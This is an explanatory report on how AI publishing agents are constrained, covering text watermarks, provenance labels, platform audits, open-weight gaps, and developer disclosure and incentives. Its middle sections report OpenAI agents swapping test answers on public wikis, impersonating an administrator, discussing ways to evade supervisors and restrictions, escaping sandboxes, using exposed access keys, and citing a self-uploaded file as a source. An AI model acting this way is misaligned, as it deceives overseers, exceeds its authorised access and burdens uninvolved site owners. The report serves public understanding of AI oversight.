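A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, on how well it would fit next. Before each choice, the watermarking software feeds the previous token into a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest, and then adds a small bonus to the scores of the favoured tokens. The bonus tips the choice towards a favoured token when several would fit equally well, but makes almost no difference when only one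 fits. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone who knows how the generator works can rebuild the lists and count the favoured tokens without access to the model.

The test for the watermark is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of those that were on the favoured list, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that the software favours at each step. Text without the watermark should contain about γT favoured tokens by chance. The square root is the standard deviation of that number, which measures how much it usually varies by chance. So z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γT. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest declaring a text watermarked if z is above 4, which in theory happens by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 texts without the watermark.

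Suppose the software favours half the vocabulary (γ = 0.5) and the bonus is strong enough that 65% of the tokens are favoured. A text of 200 tokens then has 130 favoured tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. With 25 tokens, the excess is 3.75 and the standard deviation is 2.5, so z is only 1.5. About one human text in 15 would score that high by chance. The next table adds other lengths and a stronger watermark.

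| Length in tokens | z with 65% favoured | z with 80% favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 150 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 8.5 |

With the weaker watermark, the 150-token posts in the tram example would on average score below the threshold. Even at 200 tokens, the average score is only just above the threshold of 4, and about 40% of marked texts would fall below it by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested a stronger watermark, with about 80% favoured tokens, and detected 98.4% of 200-token texts. A 25-token text with the same share of favoured tokens would still miss the threshold.

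Developers can't make the bonus as large as they like, because a large bonus pushes the model towards words that fit less well. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) gives a formula for predicting the share of favoured tokens from the size of the bonus, and its predictions closely matched the shares observed in several models. The formula should make it easier to choose a bonus, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

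The watermark is also weak when the model has little choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that most of the texts they failed to detect were passages the model had memorised and reproduced almost word for word. A post that mainly quotes a document or lists names and dates is probably hard to detect for the same reason.

False alarms may be more common than theory predicts. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the z-test wrongly flagged 12, 34 and 56 of 500 texts at three settings, more than theory predicted each time. The paper promotes a rival test, which is a motive for finding faults in this one, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe one likely cause themselves. If a human text repeats a pair of words many times and the watermark happens to favour the second word after the first, the test counts that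 word every time. They recommend counting each pair once. Even at the theoretical rate, a platform that tested a million human posts a day would wrongly label about 30 as machine-made.

### SynthID-Text

Google's SynthID-Text is, according to its developers, the first text watermark in use at large scale. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes how it chooses each token by a tournament. In a small version, the software draws eight candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a random-looking score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The candidate with the higher score in each pair wins, with ties broken at random. The winners meet in a second round with new scores, and then in a final. The detector checks whether a text's tokens have unusually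 high scores.

Because the candidates come from the model's own probabilities, the method can leave each token's chance unchanged when averaged over all possible random scores. The watermark should therefore not make the writing worse. Google tested this on nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot, some of them watermarked. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01 percentage points and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02, both well within what chance would produce. In a separate test on a smaller model, the watermark added 0.57% to the time per token. Developers therefore can't easily argue that watermarking text slows their models too much or annoys users.

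SynthID-Text's benefit to readers is less clear. Like the older method, it has difficulty with short texts and with passages where the model has little choice of words. Dathathri and colleagues accept that editing and paraphrasing weaken the watermark, and that other people may be able to forge it, making human text look like Gemini's. SynthID-Text also identifies only text from models that use it, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote something.

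Detectors that work without a watermark look for statistical patterns in the writing. Dathathri and colleagues say that these detectors perform inconsistently and may wrongly flag text by non-native speakers more often. Substack, the newsletter platform that hosts Claude Opus 3's essays, introduced such a detector for posts published from 21 July 2026. Publishers can disable it on individual posts, according to Black Enterprise's *YouTube, LinkedIn And Substack Crack Down On AI-Generated Content* (2026). An operator can therefore turn it off to avoid revealing that an agent wrote a post.

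### Signed metadata and platform labels

Content Credentials, a standard that Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other companies began developing in 2021, lets a picture or video file carry a record of where it came from, including details such as the camera or AI system that made it. A digital signature reveals any change to the record, but it is little help if someone removes the whole record, because nothing is left to check. Some developers also hide a watermark in the image itself, which is harder to remove.

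A signal in an AI-generated file informs the public only if a platform reads it and displays a label. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The file contained Content Credentials that named OpenAI. All eight platforms removed the credentials, and only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to open. Several of the platforms' owners belong to the group that oversees the Content Credentials standard.

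Larger audits have found more labels, but many gaps:

| Date | Auditor | Material | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI Forensics | AI images and video in search results | About half on TikTok, 23% on Instagram |
| October 2025 | Indicator | 516 test posts on five platforms | 33% |
| March 2026 | Indicator | More than 200 test items on five platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
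| September 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues | 59 test uploads on four platforms | 61% |
| August–September 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues | 43 deepfakes found through searches on risky subjects | 33% |

The figures from AI Forensics, a research group, cover other people's posts, and its Instagram figure is based on only 13 of them. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made its own test material, so it knew that every item should have had a label. Its second audit used three companies' tools and found that every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten tools and found labels on 14 of 17 uploads to Instagram. Instagram may have improved greatly between March and September, but the tests differed too much to be sure.

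The audits suggest that most of the problem lies with the platforms. In the September test, 15 of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues made carried a signal that free tools could detect. TikTok labelled neither of the two files from OpenAI, while Instagram and X labelled both. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had labelled all the OpenAI material in Indicator's test in March. Platforms can therefore label files reliably when the developer marks them and the platform looks for the mark.

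Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump" and found 43 deepfakes, which they define as realistic generated or altered material that could pass for authentic. Only 14 carried a platform's label. Across their whole sample, the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The sample is small, and the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing deepfakes.

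Posts from accounts run by agents were among those TikTok was least likely to label. Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise a second AI Forensics study, from August 2025, which found that the operators of such accounts had labelled 30% of the posts and mentioned AI in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%. At that time, a viewer usually learned that an agent had made a post only if its operator disclosed it.

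Labels on some items may also make unlabelled ones seem more truthful, according to evidence discussed in *Full Steam Ahead, But Towards What?* on European Law Blog. If a third of deepfakes have labels, the other two-thirds may be more convincing as a result. The same post describes other experiments in which labels made people doubt accurate claims, so the overall effect on public understanding is uncertain. People who want to check an item have few good tools. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for only six of thirteen companies, and fooled five of the six.

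These audits measure how often platforms label images and video, but not written posts, which are the main output of an agent like MJ Rathbun. EU law has required developers to mark AI output since August 2026, with extra time for some existing systems, so the next audits may show better results.

### Open weights and several providers

The limits work best for an ordinary operator who rents one model, keeps the default settings and means no harm. Trained refusals stop many direct requests for abuse at almost no cost. The classifier in the example cuts harmful items from 100 a day to 5 before anyone reviews the flags. A rate limit keeps a faulty agent from publishing thousands of posts while its operator is asleep. Most operators probably fit this description, so developers have good reason to keep improving the limits.

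Several layers can also do much better than one. If three limits each miss 10% of harmful posts and their mistakes are unrelated, only one harmful post in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three miss the same 10%, the second and third add nothing. Limits often do fail on the same posts. For example, a false accusation in calm, well-formed prose may get past the model's training, the classifier and a hurried approver because nothing about it looks wrong.

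Operators who run open-weight models, or who divide the work among providers as MJ Rathbun's operator did, lose much of this protection:

| Limit | With open weights | With several providers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present at first, but further training can remove them | Each model receives only part of the task |
| System prompt | The operator writes all of it | The operator's rules still apply if every model receives them |
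| Output classifier | Absent unless the operator adds one | Each provider screens only its own model's text |
| Account monitoring | The developer has no account to monitor | Each provider has a fragment of the activity |
| Rate limits | The operator's hardware sets the pace of writing | The providers' allowances add up |
| Approval gate | Up to the operator | Up to the operator |
| Provenance marking | The operator can leave it out | One post may contain different marks, or stretches with none |

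Watermarks show the effect of dividing work between models most clearly. Suppose a 200-token post contains 100 tokens from a model with the 65% watermark and 100 from a model without one. The watermarked half has about 65 favoured tokens and the other half about 50, so z is 2.1, compared with 4.2 if the whole post were watermarked. Testing the watermarked half alone gives 3.0, which is still below the threshold. This can happen without the operator intending it, since many people use one model to draft and another to edit.

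Open weights also weaken watermarks. Both text watermarks are applied by the software that picks each token, not by the model's weights, so whoever runs that software decides whether to use them. Dathathri and colleagues concede that watermarking is hard to enforce on open models that many people run themselves. A developer could try to train a watermark into the weights, but operators might remove it by training the model further, as they can with refusals.

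Giving up open-weight models would have major drawbacks. These models let researchers examine how models behave, let a clinic or a newspaper keep confidential text on its own machines, and let small operators avoid depending on a few companies. Giving them up also would not affect the copies that people have already downloaded. When an operator who runs such a copy also removes the approval gate, the main technical limits left are those set by the company that hosts the posts.

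## Who finds out when an agent publishes without permission?

When a technical limit fails, self-regulation relies on the developer to notice the failure and tell the people it affects. The best-documented test of this began in May 2026, when agents that OpenAI was training or testing started posting on public wikis, which are websites that visitors can edit. The agents left about 18,000 posts, most by late June. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) quotes the researchers who found the posts as saying the agents were supposed to read the internet but not write on it. OpenAI was well placed to notice the posts because it was running the models itself.

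### What happened to DSEWiki

DSEWiki is a roughly 25-year-old German-language site for software developers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents first managed to post there on 24 May, and the site eventually held about 17,000 of the 18,000 posts.

The agents were mostly writing for each other. The researchers believe OpenAI had them look up facts online in several rounds, with much less time after the first, and gave some agents questions that others had already answered. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* reports that the agents used the wiki to tell one another which questions might come next. They also swapped answers and discussed ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Some posed as one of the site's administrators by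 using an almost identical username.

The site's volunteer administrator noticed the posts on 2 June, nine days after the first one, and began deleting them. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits, or roughly 1,860 a day, according to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). Deleting them at ten seconds each would have taken more than five hours a day, and the researchers say the administrator could not keep up.

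Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts DSEWiki and five other wikis that the agents used. He told Reuters that DSEWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal* reports that editing the site has required a password since early September. This is a small loss for a site that received about two edits a year, but a busy wiki, which depends on strangers to correct it, would lose much more by adding a password.

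### How outsiders traced the posts

The researchers belong to the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety organisation. In late August they were searching the web for agents acting without permission, and nobody had tipped them off about DSEWiki. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September.

The first clues to who ran the agents were their account names and network addresses. About half of the more than 3,700 names referred to OpenAI, and about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* rightly calls this evidence circumstantial, since anyone can name an account after OpenAI and Azure has many customers. The timing is stronger evidence. On 21 June, addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco began browsing the site the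 way a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own.

The number of agents is unknown, because one agent could have used several of the 3,700 names. Nobody outside OpenAI has explained how the agents came to use this wiki. Willison suggests that training may have reinforced the choice, so that later agents could go straight to it. There was also a short burst of edits on a different topic on 1 and 2 July, perhaps because OpenAI's fix was incomplete or a different group of agents had found the site.

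After the report came out, other people searched elsewhere for identical strings of text, matching usernames and the same obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reports that by 9 September, six investigators or groups had each found more than 10 further sites. The highest count was 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 and link-shortening services at two universities.

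Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the chemistry wiki received only about 30 edits. More worryingly, the agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to fetch public crime statistics from an FBI site. In the process, they wrote one user's key into a public log at Vanderbilt University.

Most of the later finds are weaker than the original. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes most of them as a handful of posts, many unconfirmed and most not traced to any company. Reuters could not verify every claim. Sydney Von Arx, one of the Nightingale researchers, said of the total, "We have no idea how much is out there."

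The overlap between the lists could give a rough estimate of the total number of sites. Suppose one group finds 18 sites, another finds 23, and 15 appear on both lists. The standard estimate is then 18 × 23 / 15, or about 28. The 15 is only an example, and the method assumes that the groups searched independently. Many of these investigators started from the same German data, so they would tend to find the same sites, and the estimate would probably be too low.

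### What OpenAI knew and whom it told

OpenAI did not say in its 5 September statement when it had learned of the posts. If the visits on 21 June were by employees investigating the posts, OpenAI knew about them 28 days after the first post on DSEWiki and 75 days before the public did.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI told outsiders about the wiki posts |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | Someone on OpenAI's network visits DSEWiki | Nothing known |
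| 22 June | The posting stops | Nothing known |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its agents carried out a separate breach of the AI company Hugging Face | Nothing known |
| 10 August | 29 members of Congress ask OpenAI about that breach and any others | |
| 31 August | OpenAI replies to Congress | A footnote mentions "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish | It cannot respond yet, because the researchers declined to show it the findings in advance |
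| 5 September | OpenAI posts a statement on X | Its agents "wrote to several internet sites" |
| 7 September | The European Commission confirms that it has an incident report on the wiki from OpenAI | The Commission will not say when the report arrived |
| 9 September | Reuters reports on the further sites | A wider review has found nothing as severe as the Hugging Face breach |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a disclosure framework | It reports six other cases |

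The reply to Congress is the hardest entry to defend. Casar (2026) and 28 colleagues had asked how often in the past year a model inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to affected third parties. The wiki posts fit that description. The lawmakers also asked how often the models had reached the internet without authorisation. Read narrowly, that question excludes the wiki posts, because these agents had permission to be online. On 2 September, two days before the story broke, Casar complained that the footnote, which may not refer to the wiki, neither described nor counted the activities it mentioned.

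It is unclear whether European regulators learned of the posts before the public did. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe. Fifteen days from 21 June would have been 6 July. But *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the EU code OpenAI signed sets deadlines only for other kinds of event. The Commission has since opened an inquiry, according to *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (LB.ua, 2026), which cites Euronews.

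### The charge of concealment and OpenAI's reply

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said some of the company's investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of such activity, but others at OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted. Nolan adds that unnamed employees described pressure from executives to say nothing.

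US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had not disclosed the incident and how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages on public websites over several weeks. He also cited a Time magazine report in which an OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". According to The Next Web, OpenAI has a pattern of publishing categories of risk but withholding individual events. The day before the wiki story broke, the company had released its GPT-6 Astra model with a warning that the model sometimes tries to evade human oversight.

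OpenAI's fullest reply is its statement of 5 September, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full. The company says it has historically treated misalignment, a model's failure to do what people intend, as a research question and reported it in research publications. It says it handled the Hugging Face breach differently because the breach affected both companies' security, and that it disclosed its own part the day after it began working with Hugging Face. It says it had already described agents using the internet in unintended ways and considered the wiki incident "similar to the ones we'd shared". It accepts that its practices "need to expand", and says that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear reporting standard and that it is working with dozens of government agencies. A spokesperson told Reuters, "Claims that our legal team discouraged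 investigation of the incident are false."

This reply suggests that OpenAI already knew about the posts and had chosen how to classify them. The alleged motive is less certain, because it rests on anonymous sources. Willison finds a cover-up hard to understand when the evidence was on public websites. The objection is fair, but the evidence had been public for more than two months before the researchers connected it to OpenAI, so keeping quiet did delay the criticism.

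OpenAI's comparison with its earlier reports is weak for the people affected. A research publication about a type of behaviour may help other researchers, but a wiki's administrator can't use it to find out who is filling the site with posts or whom to ask to stop. OpenAI said it was still notifying parties that its models had affected in less significant ways. By 9 September it had not contacted Leitner, although he hosts six of the wikis.

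Outside reviewers had little chance of finding most of the wiki posts. OpenAI had invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face breach, but according to Casar it limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the wiki posts fell outside that period.

### The September framework

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out voluntary rules for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. Under it, OpenAI's researchers report incidents to its senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The company may tell the public about a case before it has finished investigating or fixing it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers,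 outside researchers and regulators.

The framework is an improvement because it covers cases that don't look like ordinary security breaches. OpenAI had excused its silence about the wiki by saying that case didn't look like one. But the company still decides what to report. Under the framework, the same leaders could still have concluded in June, as OpenAI did, that the DSEWiki posts resembled something already published. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has limits and that lawmakers should expand existing laws to cover such incidents.

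Two of the cases OpenAI released with the framework involve unauthorised publication. In October 2025, the company was testing whether a model could cite public data. The model couldn't find the data it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite that file as its source. In April 2026, a group of agents was supposed to complete a workbook using only local files. When they had trouble sharing the files, one agent put them on the public internet and sent the others a link.

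The October case is arguably more relevant to public debate than anything on DSEWiki. A reader who checked the citation would have found a real file at a working address, with no sign that the model had put it there moments earlier. The case became public about 11 months after it happened. OpenAI says it observed the six cases in the last six months, which doesn't fit an October incident unless the company noticed it much later.

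### Do alarmed accounts overstate what the agents did?

AFP's *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the Hugging Face attackers agent "civilisations". Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, replied that the incident was not a "nothing burger", but that such language risked turning an avoidable failure of security and governance into theatre.

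The DSEWiki posts give his argument some support. Satter and Seetharaman write that the activity on the wikis falls short of hacking and is in some ways closer to spam. The agents mainly wanted answers to a timed test, like students leaving notes for each other in a bathroom during an exam. Agents called themselves a "swarm" in only three posts, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. Hardly anyone was reading the wiki, so the posts are unlikely to have misled the public.

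Thomas Larsen, a Nightingale researcher who co-wrote the widely read AI forecast *AI 2027*, takes the opposite view. He told Axios that he had not expected such clear disregard for a developer's intentions this soon. Besides swapping answers, the agents discussed possible attacks on the wiki and ways to hide from their supervisors, and they continued after the administrator started deleting their posts.

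Marcus's description seems closer to the evidence, because the pressure of a timed test explains most of what the agents wrote without assuming any larger plan. But it doesn't make OpenAI's conduct look better. If the posts were little more than spam, OpenAI could have told the administrator about them easily and without much embarrassment. Leitner said that "the people and organizations behind" the machine were responsible, not the machine itself.

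### Who noticed first in other cases

In July 2026, OpenAI itself disclosed that a model had posted to GitHub without permission. The model got out of its sandbox, which OpenAI describes as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud, and opened a pull request, the kind of proposed code change that MJ Rathbun had sent to matplotlib. It submitted the change to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, six later records in a row used the change, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited it. Because the change was evidently good, other contestants had little reason to complain, and the public might never have learned of the escape if OpenAI hadn't disclosed it.

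thezvi points out that these models mostly seem to escape in order to announce that they have finished a task, which makes the escape easy to notice. A model that got out for another reason might not announce anything.

In the third case, the tester was an outside body, the UK AI Security Institute. On 4 August it revealed that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions during its cybersecurity tests. Casar and colleagues describe the actions as dealings with real external accounts and services that the task did not require. An evaluator's job is to look for such actions, and it has less reason than the developer to keep them quiet.

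A more recent case looks more like DSEWiki. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. OpenAI's framework was almost three weeks old by then. Januschewsky (2026) stresses in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that Wikimedia itself discovered the activity and that OpenAI had not reported it.

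| Case | Who noticed | Who told the public | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSEWiki | The administrator, then apparently OpenAI | Outside researchers and Reuters | 9 days to the administrator, about 28 to OpenAI, 103 to the public |
| GitHub post | OpenAI | OpenAI | Public in July 2026 |
| British tests | The UK AI Security Institute | The institute and OpenAI | Public on 4 August 2026 |
| File uploaded as a source | OpenAI | OpenAI | About 11 months to the public |
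| Wikimedia's sites | Wikimedia | Wikimedia | Public on 5 October 2026 |

The Next Web goes too far in arguing that automated monitoring has not caught any of the agent breakouts at OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone at OpenAI had apparently found DSEWiki by 21 June, possibly because of an internal alert. Casar also says that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity twice before the Hugging Face breach and that the company let the tests continue. The weak point may have been how people responded to alerts, in which case better detection software would not have helped much.

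Disclosure by one company can also lead another to look for similar failures. After OpenAI's first incident became public, Anthropic audited 141,006 test runs and found breakouts of its own. This is probably the best practical argument for reporting even minor cases, since a developer is unlikely to search its records for a failure it has never heard of.

The five cases, all involving OpenAI, show that a developer can control its agents, have access to their records and still leave a volunteer to deal with the results. But so few cases, from one developer, can't show how often agents publish without permission or whether OpenAI is worse than its competitors. OpenAI may have attracted more attention or run more agents. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, have also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express.

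The list also leaves out everything that nobody noticed. The agents on DSEWiki were unusually easy to find because they put OpenAI's name in their usernames and wrote thousands of posts on a site where almost nobody else wrote. An agent that left ten sensible comments on a busy forum would probably escape notice. To estimate how common such cases are, outsiders would need to know how many runs a developer had checked and how many of those included unauthorised posts. Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI for some of this information in August, but its reply did not include it.

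## Do companies keep rules that they can rewrite?

OpenAI wrote its own disclosure rules of September 2026 and can amend them without asking anyone. The same is true of most limits that developers place on publishing agents, from usage policies to promises to test a model before release. Companies often keep such rules, but critics argue that they will keep a rule only while doing so requires little sacrifice, even if everyone who works there is honest.

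### The argument from incentives

The argument has four premises:

- Harm falls mainly on outsiders. MJ Rathbun's article hurt Scott Shambaugh, who was not a customer of the companies whose models wrote it.
- Restraint costs market share. An agent that waits for approval is slower and more tiresome to use than one that doesn't, so some customers will switch.
- Outsiders can't verify compliance. The public learned about OpenAI's agents on DSEWiki 103 days after their first post.
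- A promise doesn't bind firms that never made it.

If all four hold, a developer that keeps a burdensome rule mostly benefits strangers. It can't prove that it deserves any credit, and it may lose business to a competitor that promised nothing. Some developers accept part of this argument. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the competing developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse.

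### A game with two firms

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell publishing agents to small businesses like the bicycle shop. Each must decide whether its agents will wait for a person's approval before every post. The table shows each company's profit in one round, such as a product release, with A's profit first. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | B keeps approval gates | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
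| A keeps approval gates | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| A drops them | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps its gates, A earns 6 by keeping its own and 8 by dropping them, because impatient customers leave B for A. If B drops its gates, A earns 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them. A earns more without gates whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both drop their gates. Each then earns 4 instead of the 6 they would have earned if both had kept their gates, perhaps because a series of scandals has put customers off publishing agents altogether. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

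A penalty can change the outcome. Suppose a company that drops its gates pays a penalty F with probability p, for an average cost of p × F. Before any penalty, dropping the gates gains a company 2 if its rival keeps its gates and 1 if its rival drops them. If p × F exceeds 2, a company does better by keeping its gates whatever its rival does. If p × F is between 1 and 2, each company does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one may keep its gates while the other drops them. Weak enforcement can therefore leave the company that keeps its gates with a profit of only 3.

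If detection is certain, a penalty just above 2 is enough. If the chance of detection is 1 in 20, the penalty must exceed 40, five times the most a company can earn in a round.

A single round is unfair to self-regulation, because real companies compete for years and can respond to each other. Suppose A keeps its gates until it finds out that B has dropped its own, and then drops them for good. By dropping its gates, B earns 8 a round until A notices and 4 a round afterwards, instead of a steady 6. Let d be how much B values profit in the next round relative to the same profit now, and let k be the number of rounds A takes to notice. B does better by keeping its gates if

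d^k > 1/2

With d = 0.9, B should keep its gates if A would notice their removal within six rounds (0.9^6 is about 0.53), but not if A would take seven (0.9^7 is about 0.48). So two companies can keep restraining themselves without any law, as long as each can see fairly soon what the other is doing.

The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies. Both would like a common rule because they lose money without one. If scandals cost them so little that dropping the gates together earned them 7 each instead of 4, neither would want such a rule, and people like Shambaugh would still be harmed.

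### GPT-2 and the promises of 2023

OpenAI showed early restraint in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abusive posts. It released larger versions in stages and then the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

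This counts in favour of self-regulation, since no law required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had no commercial product built on the model, so it gave up little by waiting. OpenAI also couldn't stop others from building something similar. Two researchers from Brown University had already released their own model of the same size in August.

By 2023 the leading developers had products to sell. In July of that year, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made promises at the White House about safety, security and trust. The White House also said in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that the government would prepare an executive order and pursue legislation, so it did not present the promises as a replacement for law. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary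 Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in 2024. One of the promises was to help people recognise AI-made sound and pictures, but it didn't cover text.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

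A company can score zero on this scale because it did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did. Companies also have a decent reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't verify compliance than that companies broke their promises. In the game, a company has less reason to keep its promise when it can't see whether its rival has kept its own.

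### When the company changes the rule

A company can also stop following a rule without breaking it, by changing the rule first. OpenAI did this with its rule on persuasion, a risk that matters more to publishing agents than most of the risks that developers track. Under the original version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, OpenAI tested models for persuasion and other listed risks. It was not supposed to release a model that still scored "high" on any of them after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off the list. It said it would handle the risk in other ways, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning.

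The change is defensible, because a persuasive model's effect on public debate depends heavily on who uses it and how many people they reach, and a test before release can't measure either. But the old rule could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model, while the ban on campaigning restricts its customers, and OpenAI has to catch them breaking it. Later that year, Hackenburg and colleagues published their first experiments on how persuasive models could be.

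The same revision allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it said so publicly. A company in the game reasons the same way when its rival has dropped its gates, and drops its own because it then earns 4 instead of 3.

Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful one takes its place. But if every developer reasons this way, none will pause when it is level with its rivals, which is when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest.

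Both changes were public, and each company could truthfully say it was following its own policy before and after the change. Someone who relied on the old version had no way to hold the company to it. Laws change too, but a legislature usually has to debate and vote first, and the companies affected don't have the final say.

### What agent developers disclose

The companies that sell agents disclose even less than the companies that train the models. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in their index, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four of the 30 agents had a safety document written specifically for that agent.

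Again, missing information doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. Many of these products are built on models whose developers publish safety results, but a test of the model alone doesn't cover the memory, schedule and stored credentials that turn it into a publishing agent. If the bicycle shop's owner wanted to compare two agents by how often they publish false claims about named people, she would probably find no figures for either and have to choose by price and convenience. A developer that spent money on reducing false claims would then gain nothing from her choice.

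Publishing such an index can put pressure on developers because customers and reporters can see which companies have said nothing, though they can't use it to check whether what the others said is true.

### The White House accord

The newest industry promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that it is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page text says that it may make sense to turn its measures into law over time, according to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The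 Western Journal, 2026). The vice president said on the day of the signing that the administration prefers for now to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The accord set no dates. Officials met the signatories again on 3 December, 65 days later, and the White House then announced some dates. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement.

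| Part of the accord | What the companies promised in September | What they agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to prevent unintended access to other systems | To announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | To form the team by 31 December 2026 |
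| Outside auditor | To have an independent body assess the controls | To hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the controls and receive the reports | To "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

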